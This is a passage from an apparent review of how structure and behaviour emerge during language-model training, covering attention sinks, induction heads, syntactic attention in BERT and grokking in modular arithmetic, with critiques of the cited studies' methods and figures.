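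In Pythia, the induction heads and the first sinks both appear between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Pythia's ratio of 50 in the table is misleading because it compares the start of one change with a late stage of another. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that sinks and very large activations at the first token emerged together around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, in the 410-million and 6.9-billion-weight Pythia models. Sinks in Pythia may therefore start to form at about the same time as induction heads and then take most of training to spread.

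Even the later dates depend on arbitrary cutoffs. Xu dates the 30 percent milestone for sinks in Pythia to the checkpoint at 80 billion tokens. But Xu's counts for each layer show that 38 of the model's 128 heads, or 29.7 percent, were already sinks at the previous checkpoint, at 21 billion. With one more sink, the date would have been 21 billion.

Xu describes OLMo's jump from 7 to 70 percent as a sharp transition between adjacent published checkpoints. But the two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, and in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), AI2, which trained the model, promises a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The jump may have lasted up to 147 billion tokens, half the length of Pythia's whole training run, so Xu's sample is too sparse to show whether it was abrupt.

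The number of checkpoints is unclear. Xu writes that the study covers ten per model, 30 in all, but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. One results table has ten rows for Pythia, and Xu also mentions an OLMoE checkpoint that is not on the list.

It is also unclear why the models differ. Xu says that OLMo and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM, and concludes that OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design made sinks spread more gradually. But according to AI2, OLMo 1B was trained on the Dolma 1.7 dataset, and *OLMoE* (2024) describes OLMoE's training data as a mix of DCLM and Dolma. The two models therefore differ in both data and architecture, and either could explain the difference in how sinks spread.

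Preventing either sinks or induction heads from forming is a better way to test whether they depend on each other. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared models of the Pythia 410M design with and without a learned gate on the output of their attention layers. In the ordinary model, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers. The gate kept it much lower throughout training. Xu also found that sinks appear first in the middle layers, and never in the first two. If induction heads formed at the usual time in the gated model, sinks could not be necessary for them.

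### A marker that moves before induction

Xu also tracked the participation ratio, which measures how varied a head's output is. The researcher records the head's output at the second [A] for all 2,000 sequences, stacks these vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much the outputs vary in each of several perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is then

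$$\text{PR} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if a head writes in the same direction for every sequence, and 10 if its outputs are spread equally over ten directions. Physicists usually define the participation ratio as $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives similar but not identical values. For two directions with shares of 90 and 10 percent, Xu's formula gives 1.38 and the physicists' gives 1.22. The measure needs no information about the task, so researchers can see it rise before they know what a head will do.

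Head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia, or L4·H4, is the strongest induction head in the finished model. Its two markers changed as follows:

| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21.0 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 299.9 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head attended to the induction target less than it would have if its attention were spread evenly. Xu reports that induction selectivity crossed 50 after about 12 times as many tokens. But the participation ratio rose somewhere between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity crossed 50 somewhere between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the multiple could be anything from 2 to 47. In a separate check, Xu found a Pythia head with an induction selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion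 tokens. If that was L4·H4, the multiple was at most 16.

The early rise may not be the beginning of induction. The participation ratio fell by half before the head became selective, so the head may have first done something else with its context and then switched. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* described a similar early role for first-layer heads in small models.

Xu reports that the participation ratio was elevated at or before the threshold crossing for all ten induction heads in the finished models. This is a weak test because Xu does not define "elevated" or count the heads whose ratio rose but which did not become induction heads. Many other heads have high ratios. In Pythia, first-layer heads start at about 60 because their random attention mixes many tokens, and then fall. The elevated ratio preceded the crossing by one or two checkpoints for induction heads and two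 to four for sinks, but did not precede it for previous-token heads.

Xu did compare the participation ratio with behavior in a much smaller model, which has 51 million weights and was trained on children's stories with occasional questions about a "secret code" mentioned earlier in the text. Four first-layer heads stood out by their participation ratio around step 800, when the model also began to answer correctly. Removing them at step 4,000 lowered accuracy from about 96 to 20 percent, while removing four random heads in the same layer had no effect. When Xu repeated the training with other random seeds, the heads responsible were different each time.

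### Different heads take over

Within a single run, too, the heads that perform induction can change. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction threshold when any first did so with those that passed it at the end. The Jaccard overlap is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. It was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Xu doesn't list all the head counts, but these fit the reported figures:

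| | Early heads | Final heads | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 |

Different changes can produce the same overlap. OLMo kept its early head and gained two, while Pythia and OLMoE each lost three. With groups this small, a single head changes the overlap a lot, and a drop in the number of heads also lowers it. Even if Pythia's final three heads had all been among its early five, the overlap would have been only 0.6. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 when varying the selectivity threshold from 30 to 100.

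Some of the losses are too large to be artifacts of the threshold. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. By contrast, once a head became a sink, it remained one at every later checkpoint.

Xu removed the heads that lost their induction pattern, both at the early checkpoint and at the end of training, to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia, removing the three heads lowered accuracy on the repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points early in training but made no real difference at the end, by which time all three had become sinks. In OLMoE, removing the corresponding heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points early and 4.0 points at the end, by which time the two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token.

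Xu argues that finding the earlier copy is a step in induction, so these heads changed roles within the circuit instead of leaving it. The standard two-head circuit doesn't include this step, but a duplicate-token head could pass the earlier copy's position to a later head, which could then attend to the next position. One OLMoE head supports this idea. It never attended to the induction target, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. A head can therefore appear, from its selectivity score, to have left the circuit while still contributing to the behavior.

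Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads behind it change, but the accuracy figures don't quite support the claim of stability. Removing three heads earlier in training lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2 percent then. The finished model scores about 4 percent, so its accuracy on this test fell by more than half. OLMoE's accuracy also fell, from at least 10.3 percent to about 5 percent. The models may have learned to rely less on a single repeated pair of random tokens, which is rarely useful in real text. Measuring accuracy at every checkpoint, on ordinary text as well as random tokens, would show whether the behavior was as unstable as the structure.

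These results come from one training run per model, and Xu expects the particular heads that come and go to differ between runs. Still, they make it harder to date a training stage by its structure. An induction score that takes the best head at each checkpoint could stay high throughout training even as the heads change, while a score that tracks only the final induction heads back through training would miss the heads that performed induction early on.

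### What sets the date in open models

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE appear to acquire induction heads at quite different times, but most of that difference may come from the checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only batch size and context size, and predicts that induction heads form in Pythia at about 0.8 billion tokens. That fits head L4·H4, whose selectivity was 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens and had begun to rise by 1.07 billion. This agreement is not an independent check, because the formula was fitted to data that included six Pythia models.

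For OLMo, with texts of 4,096 tokens and about 2.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives roughly 0.7 billion tokens. By its first checkpoint in Xu's sample, at 2 billion tokens, one of its final induction heads had already passed the threshold. OLMoE processed about twice as many tokens per step, so the formula gives about 1.1 billion if its texts were equally long. OLMoE's date of 20 billion tokens is an upper bound and could be nearly 20 times too late. The formula's dates may be too early for such large batches, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the step at which induction heads emerged hardly changed above 128 texts per batch. The formula also dates the start of the rise in the strongest head, while Xu's criterion requires three heads to pass a threshold.

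The training settings also affect the lag between structure and behavior. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second formula for the date when the model's accuracy on repeated random text starts to rise. Dividing it by their formula for the prefix-matching score gives

$$\frac{N_{\text{accuracy}}}{N_{\text{prefix}}} \approx 20.5\,B^{-0.22}\,C^{-0.18}.$$

With 16 texts of 128 tokens per step, accuracy starts to rise after more than four times as many tokens as the prefix-matching score does. With Pythia's 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, the ratio is about 1.1, which the fits are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The two increases can therefore look like separate events in a small experiment and a single event in a large one, even when the mechanism is the same.

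The training data seem to affect whether induction heads form more than when they form. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many of the training texts contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. They also trained 60 small models on artificial text, separately varying how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it when it did. Induction heads did not form when the combination of the two was too low. For the best head to reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5, the same token had to follow about 37 percent of the time when 10 percent of tokens were repeats, but only 20 percent of the time when 50 percent were.

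Denser checkpoints would settle many of the questions about the order of these changes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found hints that induction was being learned in the public Pythia checkpoints, then retrained the 14-million-weight version and saved it every 100 steps. The denser checkpoints showed that the induction scores of the relevant heads started rising just before a second marker did. This marker was the correlation between the model's losses on different repeated tokens when its weights vary slightly. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* offers frequent early checkpoints of a newer model about the same size as Xu's. Researchers could use them to measure the loss, the ICL score and the formation of induction heads and sinks in a single run.

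## Attention to syntax and grammatical ability in BERT

In the language model BERT, some attention heads connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch and measured both these heads and the models' grammatical judgment during training. The heads specialized before the judgment improved, the clearest case of a structural change preceding a behavioral one. The researchers also intervened in training to test whether grammatical judgment depends on these heads.

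### Measuring syntactic attention and grammatical judgment

BERT is a masked language model. It learns to predict a hidden 15 percent of the tokens in each text from the words on both sides, and its loss is averaged over only the hidden tokens. Its heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens, unlike the heads in models that predict the next token.

Linguists often represent a sentence as a tree in which every word but one depends on another word, its parent. In "She painted small boats", "small" depends on "boats" and "boats" depends on "painted". Earlier researchers had found heads in finished BERT models that focus on one such relation. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure and measure it with the unlabeled attachment score:

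1. For each word and each head, they find the other word with which it exchanges the most attention in either direction. This is the head's guess for the word's parent.
2. For each type of relation, such as verb and object, they choose the head with the most correct guesses.
3. The score is the share of all relations that the chosen heads get right.

They used 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents and took the trees from an automatic parser. Many words appear next to their parents in the tree, so a head that always attended to the neighboring word would get some relations right without being sensitive to grammar. The score also uses the best heads at each checkpoint, so it could stay high while different heads took over, as Xu found for induction heads.

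The main behavioral marker is accuracy on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" is paired with the same sentence ending in "himself". To score a sentence, the researchers masked one token at a time and summed the log probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. The model was right if the grammatical sentence scored higher, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

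They trained BERT-base, which has 12 layers, with three random seeds. They analyzed checkpoints only up to step 300,000, because some runs became numerically unstable later. Each step used 256 texts of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but these settings give 13 billion.)

### A formula for the sharpest change

To date a sudden change in a marker $f$, Chen and colleagues look for the moment when its rise speeds up the most:

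$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the marker's gain over the next $\Delta$ steps, and the second is its gain over the previous $\Delta$ steps. The break is the step at which the first minus the second is largest. Suppose $\Delta$ is 5,000 steps and a score is 0.30 at step 15,000, 0.32 at 20,000, 0.50 at 25,000 and 0.52 at 30,000. The difference is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16 at step 20,000 and 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16 at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000.

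The formula therefore dates the start of a rise, so a slow rise and a fast one that begin together get about the same date. For a marker that falls, such as the loss, the formula needs its sign reversed; otherwise it gives the point where the fall levels off.

When no checkpoint exists at the required distance, the researchers estimate the marker's value from the checkpoints they have. If they interpolate linearly between checkpoints and $\Delta$ is at most the gap between them, the break always falls on a checkpoint, so the lag between two breaks is a whole number of gaps.

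### Two onsets within one drop in the loss

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Chen and colleagues found two abrupt changes during this drop. The attachment score spiked at the start, which they call the structure onset, and then leveled off while the loss kept falling. Later in the drop, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, which they call the capabilities onset.

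The paper marks both onsets on the graphs for each seed but doesn't report the lags in steps. Both onsets lie within a drop that lasts about 10,000 steps, so the lag can't be much longer than 10,000 steps (about 1.3 billion tokens). The capabilities onset therefore came at most about 1.5 times as many steps into training as the structure onset.

Whether structure came before behavior depends on the behavioral marker. The loss began its steep fall at the structure onset, and most of the GLUE scores jumped then too. Of the three behavioral markers, only BLiMP, which tests grammatical judgment, had its break later. Most of its 67 sets improved clearly at the capabilities onset, but accuracy on some had fallen at the structure onset.

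The models' complexity changed between the onsets as well. Chen and colleagues mainly used a measure called intrinsic dimension, which is unrelated to the LLC. It estimates how many independent directions a model's representations of different texts vary in. For each text, they compared the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest other texts. If the points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, then

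$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d},$$

so the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.07 for ten. The estimated dimension fell during most of training but rose between the structure onset and the capabilities onset.

A second measure, based on the squared size of the loss gradient, also rose sharply and stopped rising at the capabilities onset. But a steep loss curve almost by definition means a large gradient, so this measure adds little to the evidence from the loss drop. A third measure, the size of the weights, grew throughout training and began to grow faster at the capabilities onset. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise and fall in complexity as memorization followed by compression. The evidence for this is mostly the intrinsic dimension, since the measures changed in different ways after the capabilities onset.

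### Rewarding and penalizing syntactic attention

To test whether the ability depends on the heads, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \Bigl(\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}\Bigr).$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend on word $x_i$, and $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between grammatically related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The term uses the largest attention weight in any head, so a model can avoid the penalty only if every head gives the pair little attention.

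The table gives averages over three seeds at 100,000 and 300,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.74 | 0.74, then 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.59, then 0.63 | 0.74, then 0.77 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.69, then 0.73 | 0.67, then 0.62 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.75, then 0.76 |

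Models trained with the penalty throughout missed the later gain in grammatical accuracy and got worse between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. "Necessary" seems too strong, because the penalized models still did better than chance, and their gap with the unpenalized models was a little under two standard errors at both checkpoints. The gap grew from 7 points to 13, but the runs also varied more at 300,000 steps. The direction of the effect is consistent, though.

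In ordinary training, GLUE scores jumped together with syntactic attention at the structure onset, but the penalized models' scores had nearly caught up by step 300,000. Models may usually improve on GLUE through syntactic attention, but they could reach about the same score without it. The rewarded models showed the opposite pattern, with normal BLiMP accuracy but poor GLUE scores. Two behavioral markers that improve within the same 10,000 steps can therefore depend on syntactic attention to very different degrees.

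A penalty during training can test whether a model must develop the structure at all, which ablating a finished model can't. But because syntactically related words are often close together, the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, which could by itself hurt grammatical judgment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with syntactic attention could be responsible.

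### The strategy that appears near step 6,000

The penalized models had their own break in the loss curve at about step 6,000, long before the structure onset in the ordinary models. Chen and colleagues call this break the alternative strategy onset. To find out what the penalized models were learning, they took short segments of text, masked one token in each, and measured how well the models predicted it from the rest of the segment. Predictions improved first for the longest segments and then for shorter and shorter ones. In the ordinary models, predictions for all lengths improved at the structure onset, though the checkpoints may be too far apart to show whether some lengths improved before others.

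The penalized models' attention also depended less on distance, and each head concentrated on fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues infer that the models relied on informative words anywhere in the text instead of local grammatical structure. They describe the evidence as suggestive because attention weights don't directly measure how much a token influences the output.

The two strategies seem to compete. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before step 6,000, the models still developed syntactic attention, and after a brief penalty they developed it sooner and more strongly than usual. After a longer penalty, the spike in syntactic attention was late and weak, and when the penalty lasted long enough, the spike did not occur. When the researchers lifted the penalty during the alternative transition, the models had the worst loss, GLUE scores and overall BLiMP accuracy, and did worst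 on nearly every group of BLiMP tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that changing the training objective in the middle of an abrupt transition can do lasting damage.

The learning rate may also explain when the alternative strategy appeared. It rose over the first 10,000 steps, so the optimizer's updates were still growing at step 6,000. The structure onset came well after this warm-up, when the learning rate was falling smoothly. A run with a shorter or longer warm-up would show whether the alternative onset moves with the schedule.

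The benefit of brief suppression is small. Applying the penalty for 3,000 steps lowered the loss at step 100,000 from 1.77 to 1.75, so the model gave the hidden tokens about 2 percent more probability on a geometric average. The differences in GLUE and BLiMP were within the noise. The researchers also chose 3,000 steps from several durations because it gave the lowest test loss at that checkpoint, so the comparison favors it. By step 300,000 the advantage was gone.

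### How well the order holds up

Because accuracy can make gradual progress look abrupt, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the attention weight on the correct word instead of the attachment score, and with the relative probability of the grammatical sentence instead of BLiMP accuracy. Both measures still changed abruptly. The changes also remained abrupt when the researchers tracked training by the size of the model's weights, their distance from the starting weights or the approximate length of the path they had traveled, instead of by training steps. The optimizer suddenly taking longer steps therefore does not explain the changes.

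The best evidence for the order is that the capabilities onset still came after the structure onset when the researchers shifted the latter by lifting the penalty at different times. As in Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment, a coincidence in timing that persists when an intervention shifts the onset is more convincing than one that recurs in identical runs.

Results from MultiBERTs, an independent set of 25 BERT runs, are compatible with this order but cannot confirm it. In the five runs with public intermediate checkpoints, the attachment score and BLiMP accuracy had both risen by step 20,000, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

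In ordinary training, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply after the attachment score had leveled off. When the researchers rewarded syntactic attention, accuracy rose before the score had leveled off. Grammatical ability can therefore improve before the structure is complete, and the gap between the two onsets may depend on how quickly the structure forms. The rewarded models ended up with about the same BLiMP accuracy as the ordinary ones, so more syntactic attention did not produce greater grammatical ability.

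The amount of syntactic attention also did not predict ability across random seeds. Among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and either the loss or BLiMP accuracy, reporting $R^2$ values of −2821 and −317. An ordinary least-squares line with an intercept cannot give a negative $R^2$ on the data it was fitted to, so these numbers don't measure correlation in the usual sense, but their scatter plots also show no relationship.

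This lack of correlation is limited evidence against the causal claim because all 25 models had acquired syntactic attention. Comparing them can show only whether slightly more of it helps, not what happens to a model that has none. The penalty experiment is a better test of that, while the comparison across seeds is a better test of whether the attachment score is a good measure of grammatical ability.

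Comparisons of other models give similar results. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained small programs called probes to recover each sentence's syntax tree from a model's internal vectors, then checked whether models with better-recovered trees did better on BLiMP. None of the three kinds of probe predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. For the best-known kind, the probe's score explained about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy between models, which is not statistically significant.

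Only one group of tasks, agreement between words such as "patients" and "themselves", showed a significant relationship. But a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues had trained on word meaning instead of syntax correlated strongly with accuracy on a different group, irregular word forms. So they don't treat an isolated correlation as evidence that the syntax in a model's vectors explains its behavior. The probes used hidden vectors instead of attention. The study also covered only fully trained models, so it can't show the order in which BERT's attention to syntax and its grammatical ability develop. But it suggests that an attachment score is a poor substitute for testing grammatical ability directly.

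### Amount of data or length of training

In ordinary training, a model sees more text with every step, so a spike at step 20,000 could reflect either the time the optimizer needs or the amount of text seen. To separate the two, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained BERT-Small on fixed datasets of different sizes and evaluated each run at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The attachment score rose sharply and the loss changed abruptly over the same narrow range of dataset sizes. Too little text therefore prevents syntactic attention from forming, even if the model trains on it repeatedly.

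They also analyzed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of random ones. With $N$ sequences and tokens of dimension $D$, heads specialize when the ratio $N/D$ passes a critical value, and the error curve has a kink at that value. If the data contain several patterns of different strength, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest, so a series of stages can come from the data rather than the optimizer. The derivation relies on an unproven assumption from statistical physics, though simulations agree with its predictions.

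With little data and weak regularization, the heads in this model differentiated by fitting noise in the sample, without learning the real patterns. A structural marker that measures only how much heads differ could therefore change long before the model learns anything useful. Catteau and colleagues did not test grammatical judgment, so their experiments do not show whether the gap between the structure onset and the capabilities onset also depends on the amount of data.

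### Heads that change after the ability is stable

In newer models that predict the next token, the structure behind a grammatical ability can keep changing long after the ability appears. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten seeds of Pythia 410M. To score a point, a model had to prefer, for example, "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", so a model that always preferred the singular scored zero.

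Up to step 512, every model's accuracy was below 2 percent. By step 2,000, about 1.4 percent of the way through training, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9 percent. Yao's group then looked for the heads that carry the subject's number to the position just before the verb. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared when they replaced a head's output with its average, and how far the preference moved toward the other verb when they used the head's output from the sentence with the opposite number instead.

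In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 performed almost all of this computation early in training. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Someone who dated the structure by the main head in the finished Pythia 1B would conclude that the structure came after the behavior, whereas in BERT the structure came first.

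The number of neurons involved usually shrank as well. Yao and colleagues counted how many MLP neurons at the subject they needed to account for half of the effect. In Pythia 1B, the count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back at 41 at step 50,000. They estimated the counts by interpolating between powers of two, which may explain part of the fluctuation. In two of the smaller models, the count rebounded sharply at the same steps as their loss spiked.

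The behavior also changed somewhat. Median accuracy in the smaller models fell from 96.9 to 91.7 percent by the end of training, although their average preference for the right verb hardly changed. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent, and its remaining errors came from sentences with a noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb.

Grammatical ability can also arrive at different times for different sentences. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 2,000 steps on web text and split the BLiMP pairs by whether their key phrase had appeared word for word in that text. In five sets of pairs, accuracy reached 80 percent earlier for phrases that had appeared than for phrases that had not. The researchers modeled this comparison on grokking, in which a model succeeds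 on new examples long after it fits the training examples.

They chose the five sets partly because each showed this lag, and they dropped a sixth that didn't, so the result isn't evidence of how common such lags are. To rule out an effect of group size, they compared the lag with those from 1,000 random splits of the same proportions. But phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, and a random split doesn't control for that.

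After the models had generalized, a few heads accounted for most of the attention from the critical word to the word that determines its form. Muckatira and colleagues compared this attention only at step 100 and at the step when the unseen phrases reached 80 percent. The heads could have changed at any time in between, so the comparison does not show whether they changed before the models generalized.

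## Delayed generalization in modular arithmetic

In BERT, attention to syntax changed at most about 10,000 steps before grammatical judgment did. Small networks that learn arithmetic can show lags of similar length, and researchers know which computation produces the ability in these networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple operations. A network could fit its training examples early, stay at chance on examples it had not seen, and then answer those perfectly much later. They called this grokking, and found that networks with smaller training sets needed more training before it happened.

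Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network solves addition modulo 113. In this task, you add two numbers, divide by 113 and keep the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each update used all the training pairs, so an epoch, or one pass through the training data, was a single step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 percent.

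### How the network adds

At frequency $k$, the network represents the number $a$ as the angle $w_k a$ on a circle, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Since 113 corresponds to $k$ full turns, sums with the same remainder modulo 113 have the same angle.

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
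2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine them into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score of approximately $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where each $\alpha_k$ is a positive constant. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

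With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four networks with other random seeds used different sets of three or four frequencies.

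Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by looking for repeating patterns. When they rewrote the embedding as a sum of waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to one frequency.

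They then tested the account by removing parts of the computation. Without the ten directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output scores lowered the test loss by 70 percent, so the other frequencies were contributing slightly harmful noise.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how far the method had developed. They took the scores for all pairs of inputs, rewrote them as a sum of waves, and computed two measures:

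- For restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. A low value means that the network could answer well using the method alone.
- For excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies, kept everything else and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers are spread over all frequencies and should survive the removal, so this loss rises as the network comes to depend on the method.

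Both measures are computed from the output scores, so they are only partly structural markers. Their structural information is the choice of frequencies, which comes from the network's final weights.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
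| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves barely change. The network answers the training pairs as well as before, but it gradually relies less on memorized answers and more on the trigonometric method. Singh and colleagues' transformers also switched strategies with no sign of it in the training loss. In modular arithmetic, the new strategy is the one that works on unseen examples, but the part of the network that memorized answers still adds noise on those examples. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the reduced network's accuracy improved before the full network's did.

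The jump in test accuracy happens during the cleanup phase, when the sum of the squared weights drops sharply. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay removes the memorized solution once the circuit can solve the task. Restricted loss keeps falling through the cleanup, and its curve bends when grokking begins. This suggests that the circuit was probably still getting stronger during the jump, although they write that it forms "well before" grokking. Both the stronger circuit and the removal of the memorized solution may have contributed to the sudden improvement.

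Test loss, which has no threshold, also stays flat and then drops, so the jump in accuracy is not just an effect of its threshold.

### Three dates for one change

Judged by training loss, the change happens at about epoch 1,400. Judged by test accuracy, it happens at about epoch 10,000, seven times as late. The circuit forms gradually over the 8,000 epochs in between. If a stage requires the circuit and the ability to appear together, this case does not meet that requirement.

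Nanda and colleagues also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. This concentration rose slowly at first and then sharply during the cleanup, together with test accuracy. By this measure alone, structure and ability change together, but by excluded loss, the structure appears thousands of epochs earlier. The choice of marker depends on what the stage is supposed to explain. Test accuracy is the relevant marker for predicting how a network will behave on new inputs, while the rise in excluded loss is more useful for predicting what it is about to learn.

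The measured timing of the behavioral change also depends on the accuracy threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that requiring 99 percent accuracy instead of 95 percent can change the reported delay.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows that the measured timing of a structural change can depend heavily on how researchers read the activations. He trained transformers on multiplication modulo a prime and measured how many neurons had activation waves of the same frequency. The waves appear clearly only when the answers are listed as successive powers of a fixed number, because multiplying powers amounts to adding their exponents. For the prime 97, the neurons reached the agreement threshold on average about 1,700 steps before generalization with the answers in this order, but about 800 steps after it with the same activations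 in numerical order. The fixed threshold somewhat favors the power order, but agreement still rose earlier in that order in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime when he required an equal rise from each reading's untrained level.

Sivasankar also found that appearing before grokking is, by itself, weak evidence that a signal reflects the circuit. Memorization came before generalization in all 179 of his runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than that of any of his structural signals. Judged by lead alone, memorization would be the best sign of the circuit. The timing of agreement was only weakly related to the timing of grokking (a rank correlation of 0.18). He withdrew an earlier version's claim that agreement causes generalization because the experiment behind it had not manipulated agreement.

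Excluded loss is better evidence because it measures dependence on a known method. But researchers need the finished network to choose the key frequencies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual way to derive such measures. Nanda and colleagues mention that for modular addition, they could avoid this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This gave broadly similar curves, though it still assumes that the network will use waves. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. All five of their main runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

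### When the lag disappears

The lag depends heavily on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized immediately when they trained on 60 percent of the pairs or more, but did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 10 or 20 percent. The scale of the initial weights also matters. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that increasing it moves the same network smoothly from ordinary learning to grokking, with the data and regularization unchanged.

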